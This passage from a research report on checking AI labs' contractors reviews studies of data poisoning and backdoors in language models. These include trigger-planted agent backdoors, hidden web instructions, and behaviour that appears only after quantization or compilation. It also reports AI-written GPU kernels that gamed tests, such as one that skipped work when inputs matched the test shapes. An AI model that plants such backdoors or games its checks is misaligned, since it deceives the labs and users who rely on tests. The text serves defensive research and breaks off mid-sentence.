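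Kruger's experience shows the risk of false discoveries. In March he announced that he had solved all three large models, after running thousands of tests and comparing the weights. Jane Street's results, published in May, showed that all his answers were wrong. He had seen the dots and O's too, but had filtered them out as noise. Nobody solved Models 2 and 3, even with both sets of weights. Comparing weights narrows the search a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognize what is there.

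Comparison has shown encouraging error rates, but only in small trials. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one statistic detected every backdoored model, but in one trial it also flagged two of six clean ones. Those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the statistic flagged none of the six and still detected all the backdoored models in that trial. A lab would need this kind of adjustment in practice because outside firms choose different training settings.

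A difference also doesn't prove bad intent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) cautions that comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot separate deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of training. Its suspect models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Comparing answers can also miss behaviour that the test prompts don't bring out. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods missed a model's hidden assumption that its users were female, because the assumption rarely showed in answers to the 1,000 test prompts.

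Comparing checkpoints works best when one contractor takes a checkpoint away and returns a modified version, provided the lab kept a signed copy of the original. Compression makes the comparison harder because it alters nearly every weight and because some planted behaviour appears only once the model is compressed. Data vendors are harder to check because the difference between checkpoints from before and after post-training reflects every vendor's examples at once. To isolate one vendor's influence directly, the lab would have to train a second copy of the model without that vendor's data.

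## Would a lab notice harmful training data from a vendor?

A lab buys training data to change its model, and here the four approaches begin to produce different results. A harmful delivery can carry a valid signature and pass an exact replay, and limits on access do little to stop it. Tests of the finished model could still expose the harm, but they can miss a backdoor. Much therefore depends on whether the lab can catch harmful data when it arrives.

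### What vendors deliver, and how a lab can check it

Vendors sell four main kinds of material. Demonstrations show the model what to do. They range from a question with a good answer to a full record of someone completing a task on a computer. Ratings record which of two answers a person preferred, and labs often use them to train a reward model. Graders check the model's work automatically, for example by running tests on its code. Reinforcement learning environments are simulated workplaces where the model practises. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* lists three parts of an environment: a world of messages and documents, copies of popular applications, and tasks with prompts and graders.

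Reinforcement learning environments have become a large expense. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. SemiAnalysis explains that labs outsource much of the work because it is slow and can involve rebuilding existing websites. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment startups, and a top concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by gaming the grader. Interviewees also said that quality was hard to maintain as more people built tasks.

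| Delivery | How it could do harm | What a lab can check | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Teach a planted response to a trigger | Read a sample; search for odd words; have another model screen or rewrite the items | Items that look ordinary one at a time |
| Ratings | Favour the worse answer when a trigger appears | Have other people rate a sample again and compare | A few false ratings among many honest disagreements |
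| Graders | Give full marks for wrong or harmful work | Submit bad answers; let strong models try to cheat | Flaws that nobody thinks to try |
| Environments | Reward harmful actions, or contain hidden instructions | Inspect the code; probe what earns a reward; read records of test runs | Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions |

Graders are probably the easiest to check, because a lab can attack them before training anything. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited five benchmarks for command-line agents and found many tasks whose graders an agent could cheat, even without seeing the grader's code. When weaker models repaired graders, stronger agents succeeded in cheating less often. The same method should also find some deliberate flaws, but it would not reveal who meant harm, since honest builders make plenty of mistakes, as Anthropic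 found when it froze its own environments.

*Bait* (2026) proposes probing an environment's reward function, which turns an agent's behaviour into a score. It considers a company that trains models as a service for customers who bring their own environments. A lab that buys environments is in much the same position, because an outsider has written both the tasks and the scoring.

A training environment can be used to plant a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with its scoring. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) found that a simulator's developer could plant a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards, although it studied robotics-style agents, not language models. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models during reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. They used about 200 poisoned items (roughly 2% of the training set) and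 did not change the grader.

### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence on how little bad data is enough to plant a backdoor is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250.

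The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, that would have meant 260 million tokens. If an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, a lab can't protect itself by adding more clean data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

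The team also tested poisoning fine-tuning data, which is closer to what vendors supply. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Souly and colleagues note that labs often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

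The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. The main experiments planted one easily measured behaviour, and they did not show that it would survive post-training or that so few documents could teach something more complicated, such as a malicious action by an agent. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made the model switch from English to German. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed, so a number from one experiment may not hold for a frontier model.

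### Surviving the rest of training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic and its fellows programme, examined post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model clean post-training, with demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement learning, to turn it into an agent that works at a command line. The planted behaviour was much more dangerous than gibberish, because the agent would run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

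| Model size | Success when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path | Success when the trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates favor the attacker because they count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 attempts. Still, the backdoor survived the whole process and was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

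The attack needed far more than 250 documents, however. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to roughly half a million short documents. When the researchers used only 2,500, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the rare string fell to 1.4%, though they ran that test only once. They did not try the file path with fewer documents. Together, the two papers therefore don't show that 250 documents can plant a dangerous agent backdoor that survives full post-training.

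In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The type of behaviour may explain the difference. A general bias can affect ordinary answers, so later training may correct it, but a backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears.

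Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it is to poison a model through comments on public web pages. Most pages have no comment section, and ordinary filters removed about 94% of the pages whose injected comments had survived text extraction. Overall, an attempt on a random page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents in. A dishonest vendor could include 250 poisoned items in a delivery the lab has already agreed to buy.

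### Three ways into an agent's training data

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three points at which an outsider could corrupt an agent. In each case, the agent learned to leak a user's confidential information when a trigger appeared. The tests used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where agents handle customer requests with software tools, and WebArena, where they use websites.

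| Point of compromise | Poisoned data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor includes poisoned demonstrations in its delivery | τ-Bench: 100 examples (2.5%); WebArena: 454 (1%) | 97.1%; 99.1% |
| A developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data | 50% and 25% of the data in the earlier, poisoned training; none later | Above 90%; 100% |
| An attacker controls a tool or web page that an AI agent uses while it records demonstrations | τ-Bench: 200 examples (5%); WebArena: 1,242 (2.3%) | 100%; 91.7% |

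In the last case, the vendor can be honest. If it uses AI agents to produce demonstrations, one of them may follow hidden instructions on someone else's website, and the vendor then sells the record to the lab. Some agents would follow the hidden instructions even without poisoned training, but much less often, at 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena.

Attack success rose abruptly with the number of poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect, but the attack succeeded about 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On WebArena, the smallest number with any effect was 225. Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered.

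The defences did badly. Four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe content, screened the demonstrations before training. None caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned demonstrations from a dishonest vendor, and the one that caught that many also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones. AprielGuard, one of the four, caught 69.3% of the poisoned demonstrations from compromised websites with no false alarms. But it still missed several hundred, and 225 had been enough to start having an effect. A check of the weights identified every malicious case but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks, because the researchers had no ideal sample of normal behaviour to calibrate it with.

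Further training didn't remove the backdoor either. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the τ-Bench agent's task success rate from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent could do while leaking data. The attack was just as effective on a model with 32 billion parameters. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported attack success rates of up to 96.2% on coding agents that still did their normal work well, although the attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning process, which a data vendor does not.

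### Finding 250 bad items in a million

Suppose a vendor delivers a million items, 250 of them bad, and the lab reads n items at random. Each bad item has a chance of 1 − n/1,000,000 of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 250 stay out is about

(1 − n/1,000,000)^250

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, the lab would have to read about 11,900 items, or 1.2% of the delivery. At two minutes each, this would take one person about ten weeks. A lab could do that for an important dataset, though records of long agent tasks would take much longer to read.

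Such a sample would contain only about three bad items, and the reviewer would still have to recognize at least one of them. If a reviewer recognizes each bad item with probability r, the lab would have to read about 11,900/r items.

| Chance of recognizing a bad item | Items to read for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11,900 |
| 50% | 23,800 |
| 10% | 119,000 |
| 1% | Out of reach; reading all million gives a 92% chance |

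Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the reviewer has an independent chance of catching each bad item. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for will probably miss them all. False alarms add to the difficulty. If the reviewer wrongly suspects 1% of good items, a sample of 12,000 will produce about 120 false alarms and at most a few real finds.

Filters can miss most of the harmful data in a training set. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4.1, on short answers that gave them a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. One poisoned example asks what an API is and answers "A software intermediary." A language model that was told how the attack worked flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean data. The researchers tried 11 defences that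 work on the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the effect.

The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so they are worth running. They work best when individual items contain something odd. An attacker who has seen a vendor's normal work, as whoever stole Mercor's data may have, could make poisoned items resemble it. Draganov and colleagues thought their own examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

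A lab is more likely to notice harmful data if the vendor records who wrote each item. Suppose 4,000 freelancers wrote 250 items each, and one of them wrote only harmful ones. A sample of one item from each freelancer would be certain to include a harmful one, and reading it would take a third of the work. Signed records would make it harder for the vendor to change the names later. A freelancer who mixed good items with harmful ones would be harder to find.

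Filters can also help without finding every bad item. If a filter discarded 60% of the 250 bad items, only 100 would remain, and attacks with that many failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The vendor could respond by sending 1,000 bad items, but the lab would then need to read only about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Sampling and filtering therefore work better together, provided that reviewers can recognize bad items.

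### Reasons for doubt

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models and tested behaviours chosen because they are easy to measure. The published tests also mostly used off-the-shelf tools, whereas labs have private filters and staff who know their data. The success rates therefore may not hold at a frontier lab. But the danger does not necessarily disappear with scale, since the agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues became more reliable as models grew.

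Later training may remove some of what a vendor plants. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned demonstrations to make models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Clean preference training then cut the success rate to nearly zero. Clean fine-tuning was less effective in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). It cut the success rate of an ordinary agent backdoor from 100% to between 40% and 49%, while a backdoor designed to persist still worked 74% to 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning afterwards weakened neither backdoor further.

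These results vary too much for a lab to rely on dilution. Vendors' data also tends to arrive late in training, so less clean training follows it.

Ordinary filtering offers less protection against vendors than against the public web. Web filters screen for poor writing, repetition and the wrong language, and a professional vendor's work should have none of these. Rewriting the data removes some poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it eliminated unnatural text such as repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies remained.

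Buying from many vendors limits how much of the data any one of them supplies. This should help against attacks like Phantom Transfer, whose strength depended on the share of poisoned data. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Using many vendors should help less against backdoors with a fixed trigger, where the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.

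Mixing data from several vendors can also hide an attack spread across them. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the demonstrations and the ratings with the same trigger. In one common form of training, neither did much harm alone, but together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models. A lab that tested each vendor's data separately could have approved both datasets. When two attackers used different triggers, their poisoned data did not combine in the same way, so the danger comes from one attacker with people at two vendors, or at one vendor that supplies both kinds of data.

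On this evidence, a lab with reasonable checks would probably notice crude poisoning, such as strange strings, openly harmful answers or a grader that rewards empty work, but would probably miss a few hundred ordinary-looking items from a careful attacker. It is unknown whether so few items could plant something dangerous in a released frontier model.

### What would settle it

A lab could test its defences, including its human reviewers, by adding known bad items to real deliveries without telling the staff who check them. The test should cover demonstrations, ratings, graders and environments, and should record false alarms as well as the bad items caught.

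The lab would then have to train an isolated copy of a large model on any data that got through, complete its normal post-training, and look for the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues call for research at production scale and on midtraining, a phase after pretraining in which developers give more weight to high-quality data.

The most important numbers would be how many bad items get past the lab's checks and how many it takes to plant a dangerous behaviour that survives to release. If planting the behaviour reliably takes many more bad items than get past the checks, a lab can manage the risk from vendors by checking their data. No lab seems to have published either number.

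## Does optimization work change the model that was checked?

A data vendor's work should change the model's behaviour, while an optimization contractor's work should only make the model cheaper to run. But the contractor returns new code or new weights, so the lab may have run its safety tests on a version that no customer uses. A lab may also run several versions at once. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's, NVIDIA's and Google's chips, according to InfoQ (2025), and each kind of chip needs its own low-level code.

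### Why honest optimization changes the output

Contractors speed up models mainly by rewriting kernels, compiling and quantizing. Each can alter the model's output slightly even when everyone is honest.

A rewritten kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the original, which changes the rounding. The same thing happens when two GPUs repeat the same training step. The rewritten kernel may also calculate in fewer bits to save time.

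A compiler translates the model into a program for a particular chip and merges operations along the way. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give the example of a tiny model that calculates

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The compiler works out the constants in advance and replaces the formula with 0.1 × x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after each operation, so their results can differ slightly. Chen and colleagues tested three widely used compilers with three image classifiers, on both an ordinary processor and a GPU. Compiling always changed the output, but by less than a millionth, and the classifiers made the same decisions as before on 100 random test images.

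Compilers can also have bugs. In 2025 a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's chips affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two other faults overlapped with it, and Anthropic said the confusing mix of user reports didn't point to any single cause.

Quantization makes larger, deliberate changes to the weights. Suppose a contractor wants to store a block of four weights, 0.12, −0.53, 0.70 and 0.31, as 4-bit codes, which are whole numbers from −8 to 7. The software picks one scale for the block, divides each weight by it and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the largest weight gets the code 7, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each code by the scale to get an approximate weight.

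| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored code | Restored with scale 0.10 | Restored with scale 0.102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| −0.53 | −5.3 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.510 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.714 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.306 |

A scale of 0.102 gives the same codes but lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.00140 to 0.00094. Many popular formats therefore use a search to find the best scale. When two scales fit almost equally well, a rounding difference during the search can change which one is chosen, and every weight in the block then shifts slightly. A weight halfway between two codes can also jump a whole step. For example, a weight of 0.255 divided by a scale of 0.102 is exactly 2.5, so a tiny change in the scale decides whether its code is 2 or 3.

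The search can also use calibration statistics from sample text, which tell the software which weights to store most accurately.

### Rebuilding a quantized model

A lab can check a contractor's quantization by repeating it, but only with a full record of the inputs. None of the 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample had such a record. The sample was the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no weights. GGUF is a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers.

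An outsider could often obtain both the original weights and any calibration statistics (for up to 148 repositories). But the GGUF format has no field for the software and hardware used for quantization. Nineteen repositories listed the release of the quantization program in their written descriptions, and none listed the compiler, processor type or floating-point settings.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version from each of four repositories. With only the information that the publisher had disclosed, they could reproduce one. Two missing settings explained most of the failures:

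- whether the compiler had fused multiplications and additions, which changes the rounding
- which format the publisher had used for each part of the model, since it had kept some parts at a higher precision than the file's label implied

Once Liu and Tsai supplied both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers. Five matched on ARM processors, the kind in recent Apple computers. Two of the ARM failures were harmless because the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The third file also failed on x86. It came from an older release that adapts its code to the processor it is compiled on, and they never found the right combination.

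They also tried to recompute one model's calibration statistics from the text the publisher used. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were tiny, but quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays that hold its weights. Anyone rebuilding the quantized model therefore needs the original statistics as well as the text.

From these results, Liu and Tsai work out what a manifest must contain before anyone can check a quantized file.

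| Entry in the manifest | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the original weights | Ties the quantized file to the model that the lab approved |
| Format of every part of the model | A label such as "4-bit" does not settle it |
| Hash of the exact calibration statistics | Recomputing them gives slightly different values |
| Program release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings | Each can change the stored weights |
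| Tokenizer, chat template (which formats the conversation) and other non-weight contents | Researchers have hidden backdoors in chat templates without touching the weights |

The firm that does the quantizing should sign this manifest, because it claims to have followed the recipe. A lab could require the manifest in the contract. The result of 0 out of 198 comes from free public downloads, so it is weak evidence about what paying labs receive.

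Rebuilding could also become easier. When Liu and Tsai told the compiler not to fuse multiplications and additions, two different types of computer produced identical files in all four formats tested. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, within the margin of error. As of September 2026, this was still not the program's default setting.

### How much tampering honest variation can hide

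If honest rebuilds don't match exactly, a lab has to decide whether a difference is innocent. Liu and Tsai measured such differences in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Changing only the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit version, mostly by very small amounts. Deliberately changing one code usually moved a weight about 20 times as far, so the two kinds of change were fairly easy to distinguish in aggregate.

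The test became less sensitive when the lab knew less about how the contractor had built the file. In the most favourable case, it could detect random one-step edits to 0.02% of the weights. If the lab had to allow for all five legitimate differences in setup that the researchers measured, edits to nearly 0.2% of the weights, or about two million, could go undetected.

An attacker would choose which weights to change. Liu and Tsai made a small targeted edit that evaded all their statistical tests but changed the model's answer to two of three prompts. For example, it made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact rebuild would have exposed the edit.

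Rebuilding only a random sample of the file has the same weakness as replaying random training steps. If someone had altered 100 of the 27 million groups of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, the lab would have to check about 800,000 groups for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Behaviour that appears only after optimization

A rebuild shows that the contractor followed the recipe, but not that the original weights were safe. Chen and colleagues found that planted behaviour can stay absent from a model until an ordinary, unmodified compiler processes it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, found that behaviour planted in a language model can likewise stay hidden until someone turns on standard optimizations. The best defence they tried, further training on a small trusted dataset, cut the attack's success rate to 2% or less.

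In both papers, the attacker changed the weights before optimization and had no control over what happened afterwards. An honest optimization firm could therefore activate bad behaviour that an earlier contractor had planted. *Mind the Gap* reports a similar danger for GGUF quantization. Because the optimization itself is not tampered with in these cases, rebuilding the files reproduces the bad behaviour without revealing it.

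The 2% result is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived standard safety training, so a lab that applied this defence would still need to test the optimized model afterwards.

### Testing the version that customers will use

The simplest precaution is to run the safety tests on the exact files, code and settings that the lab will deploy. The tests may then reveal behaviour that appears only after optimization. Like any test of a finished model, they can still miss behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger.

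Testing can also find problems that a rebuild misses. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven solved at most 6 of 164 standard programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from their original weights, and every tensor matched, so the files had not been corrupted. The quantization recipe had ruined the models. For one of them, adding calibration statistics raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 at three quantization levels.

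A 15-task test that took about 30 seconds per file identified all seven useless files. Patodiya then ran further tasks on 66 files the test had not flagged and found none useless. A test this quick is worth running on every delivery, but a saboteur would make sure the returned model passes it.

Settings can affect a model's results as much as its weights do. Two other files, from Hugging Face, solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks because they lacked a chat template and the software substituted a generic one. With the correct template, they solved 98 and 101. A lab that tested a model with one template and deployed it with another could learn very little from the test about how the model would perform for customers.

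In 2026, Anthropic's internal tests missed three faults in its products, including the coding tool Claude Code, partly because staff were using different builds from customers (InfoQ, 2026). The faults were honest mistakes in the products, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. But a contractor's change to one build could also go unnoticed if staff were testing another.

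### Comparing both versions on the same inputs

A lab can also give the original and the optimized model the same inputs and compare their outputs. The lab doesn't need to know what harm to look for, but random inputs will rarely include a backdoor's trigger.

The lab can check a single kernel by comparing its output directly with the original's, but it has to allow small differences because correct kernels can round differently. Some bad kernels also fall within that tolerance. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on training an AI model to write fast GPU code, reports that a few kernels passed by returning a saved answer that happened to be close enough to the correct one.

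In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to write a faster kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The model's kernel checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The test was too narrow to catch this because its data contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as the original.

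Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. The negative numbers exposed the ReLU shortcut, and the wider tests affected results on 11.6% of the benchmark's problems. But they kept the input shapes the same, because engineers have good reasons to write kernels for particular shapes. A fault that appears only with an unusual shape or a specific value could still pass.

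### Reviewing low-level code

A reviewer who reads a kernel may notice a suspicious condition that no test input would trigger. A search found no study that measured how often human or AI reviewers catch faults deliberately planted in GPU code. The closest evidence comes from AI-written kernels that cheat on speed tests.

In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks and AI code review together rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of those that AI agents submitted. The most common trick, which accounted for 259 of the rejections, was to calculate in lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. These figures don't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many cheats passed.

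Human readers can catch what developers miss. GitHub users, for example, noticed that some *CUDA-L1* kernels did their work only after the timer had stopped. But that code was public, and a lab's private kernels may have only one or two reviewers.

AI reviewers can read far more code than people can, though published tests of them are small. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) tuned three AI reviewers to look for compilation errors, bad memory access and numerical errors, using 30 kernels for each, and tested them further on about 20 unfamiliar kernels. The reviewers were meant to filter out faulty kernels before time was spent on hardware tests, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would detect code written to mislead them. Newer models may do much better.

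Formal verification proves mathematically that code has some property, so it doesn't rely on a reviewer to spot errors. *ProofWright* (2025) used AI to verify that 74% of a set of AI-written kernels were free of memory errors and of conflicts between threads. It took about three minutes per kernel and found subtle errors that ordinary testing had missed. But it could prove that a kernel gave the right answer only for simple operations that treat each number separately. According to *LARK* (2026), the method also needed people to prepare each kernel and check the AI's annotations.

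*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) goes further with Volta, a program that checks whether two kernels calculate the same thing. It can handle matrix multiplication and several forms of attention, which are central to language models. Volta is sound, meaning that it never approves two kernels that are not equivalent. This protects a lab better than a review does, because it works however well the contractor disguised the fault. The guarantee covers only the kernels that Volta can analyse, and a harmful change could be elsewhere in the contractor's code.

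A lab can also monitor kernels while they run. *ShadowScope* (2025) does this by comparing physical signals from the GPU with a record of normal behaviour, and it detected four types of attack with up to 100% success. This would help if someone altered a kernel after the lab approved it. But if the contractor's kernel was malicious from the start, the lab would probably record the malicious behaviour as normal.

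### How the four approaches fare

The approaches work much better for quantization and compilation, where a contractor follows a recipe, than for kernels, where the contractor writes something new.

| Approach | Quantized or compiled model | Rewritten kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and record every step | Identifies the firm and lists what a rebuilder needs | Identifies who delivered the code, but not what it does |
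| Re-run the work | Exposes any departure from the recipe, if honest results match exactly | Repeats the fault, because the re-run uses the same kernel |
| Give outsiders less access | Lets the lab carry out the contractor's recipe itself | Protects the weights, but the lab still runs the contractor's code |
| Test the result | Finds ruined models, and planted behaviour if a test triggers it | Finds errors only on the inputs tested |

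Re-running is much more practical for quantization than for training. Liu and Tsai did their rebuilding on one Apple computer and one workstation, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. A frontier model would need far more memory, but the work would still be tiny compared with a training run. A lab might also be able to buy only the contractor's recipe and quantize the weights itself, which would remove the contractor's chance to alter them.

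This won't work for every contractor, because some will want to keep their tools secret, and a lab that runs a secret tool has to trust it. Liu and Tsai tested only quantization on ordinary processors. They caution that methods designed for GPUs may not give exactly repeatable results, in which case the lab might have to rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) to attest that the approved program ran on the approved weights.

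For kernels, none of the four approaches is enough alone. A lab should prove equivalence where the tools allow it, and elsewhere combine broad tests with independent review. Restricting access still helps, because a contractor who has never seen the weights would find it harder to design a fault that produces a specific behaviour.

### What would settle it

A blind trial could measure how well code review works. Experienced GPU engineers would plant faults in some of a lab's real kernels and mix those kernels with untampered ones. Human reviewers, AI reviewers, verification tools and the lab's ordinary tests would each check the same set. The results should include false alarms, since a reviewer who flags half of all untampered kernels would be of little use.

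The most useful experiment on quantization would be to rebuild a frontier-sized model with a contractor's actual tools on two separate sets of machines. If the resulting files matched, the lab could make an exact match a condition of payment. Labs could also state in their published safety reports which build they tested and whether customers receive the same one.

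## Can a lab check what a serving provider runs?

A lab can examine the files an optimization contractor returns before using them, but a serving provider runs the model on its own machines, where the lab and its customers see only the requests and the answers. Even if the lab tested and signed the exact version it delivered, it still needs a way to know that this version is producing the answers.

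### What a provider could change

Someone inside a provider could tamper with the model itself or with the software around it.

| What changes | Possible harm | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Planted behaviour, or a cheaper model under the same name | Yes, if it covers the copy that is running |
| Numerical precision | Less accurate answers | Only if the stored weights change |
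| Hidden instructions placed before the user's request | Biased or manipulated answers | No |
| Code around the model | Edits to answers after the model has written them | No |
| Sampling, the step that picks each token | Unlikely or unsuitable words | No |
| Logs | False records that hide the other changes | No |

Intact weights don't prove that a model's behaviour is unchanged. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered outputs in fifteen deployments by changing only the wrapper code and settings files around the models. The attacker they consider is a developer who publishes those files, but a serving provider also controls the code and settings around the models it runs.

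Accidental faults in this layer can go unnoticed for weeks, as Anthropic's did in 2025. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's case, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. It also cites Moonshot AI's tests of companies that serve its Kimi K2 model. At some of these companies, the model's tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's.

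A lab is better placed than a customer to investigate, because it has the weights and can run a trusted copy for comparison.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The simplest audit is to send the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy, and test whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. Models pick words partly at random, so the auditor needs many answers from each. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues, who found that a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the reference weights. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since a provider may have quantized the model to save money.

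*One Token Is Enough* also describes a cheaper test. Language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, a model tends to return some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ from one model to another. An auditor can collect many one-token answers and use their frequencies as a fingerprint of the model.

Small changes are harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. The providers in each pair offered the same model at different precisions. Using eight answers at a time, the test had an AUROC (0.5 means guessing) of 1.00 for Qwen3-235B, 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The providers may have differed in other ways too, so precision might not explain all of the difference.

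The same audit flagged only 8% of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. That was barely above its false alarm rate. The researchers wanted this result, because an honest adjustment shouldn't be mistaken for a swapped model, but a lab checking its own provider would probably want to know about the adjustment.

A provider can also try to evade such tests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on output behaviour or style often have limited robustness to realistic model substitution.

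Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each answer by removing most of the randomness. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the lab use the same random seed, they get the same noise. The lab can then run the prompt and the provider's answer through its own copy and predict each token. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they differ, the lab calculates

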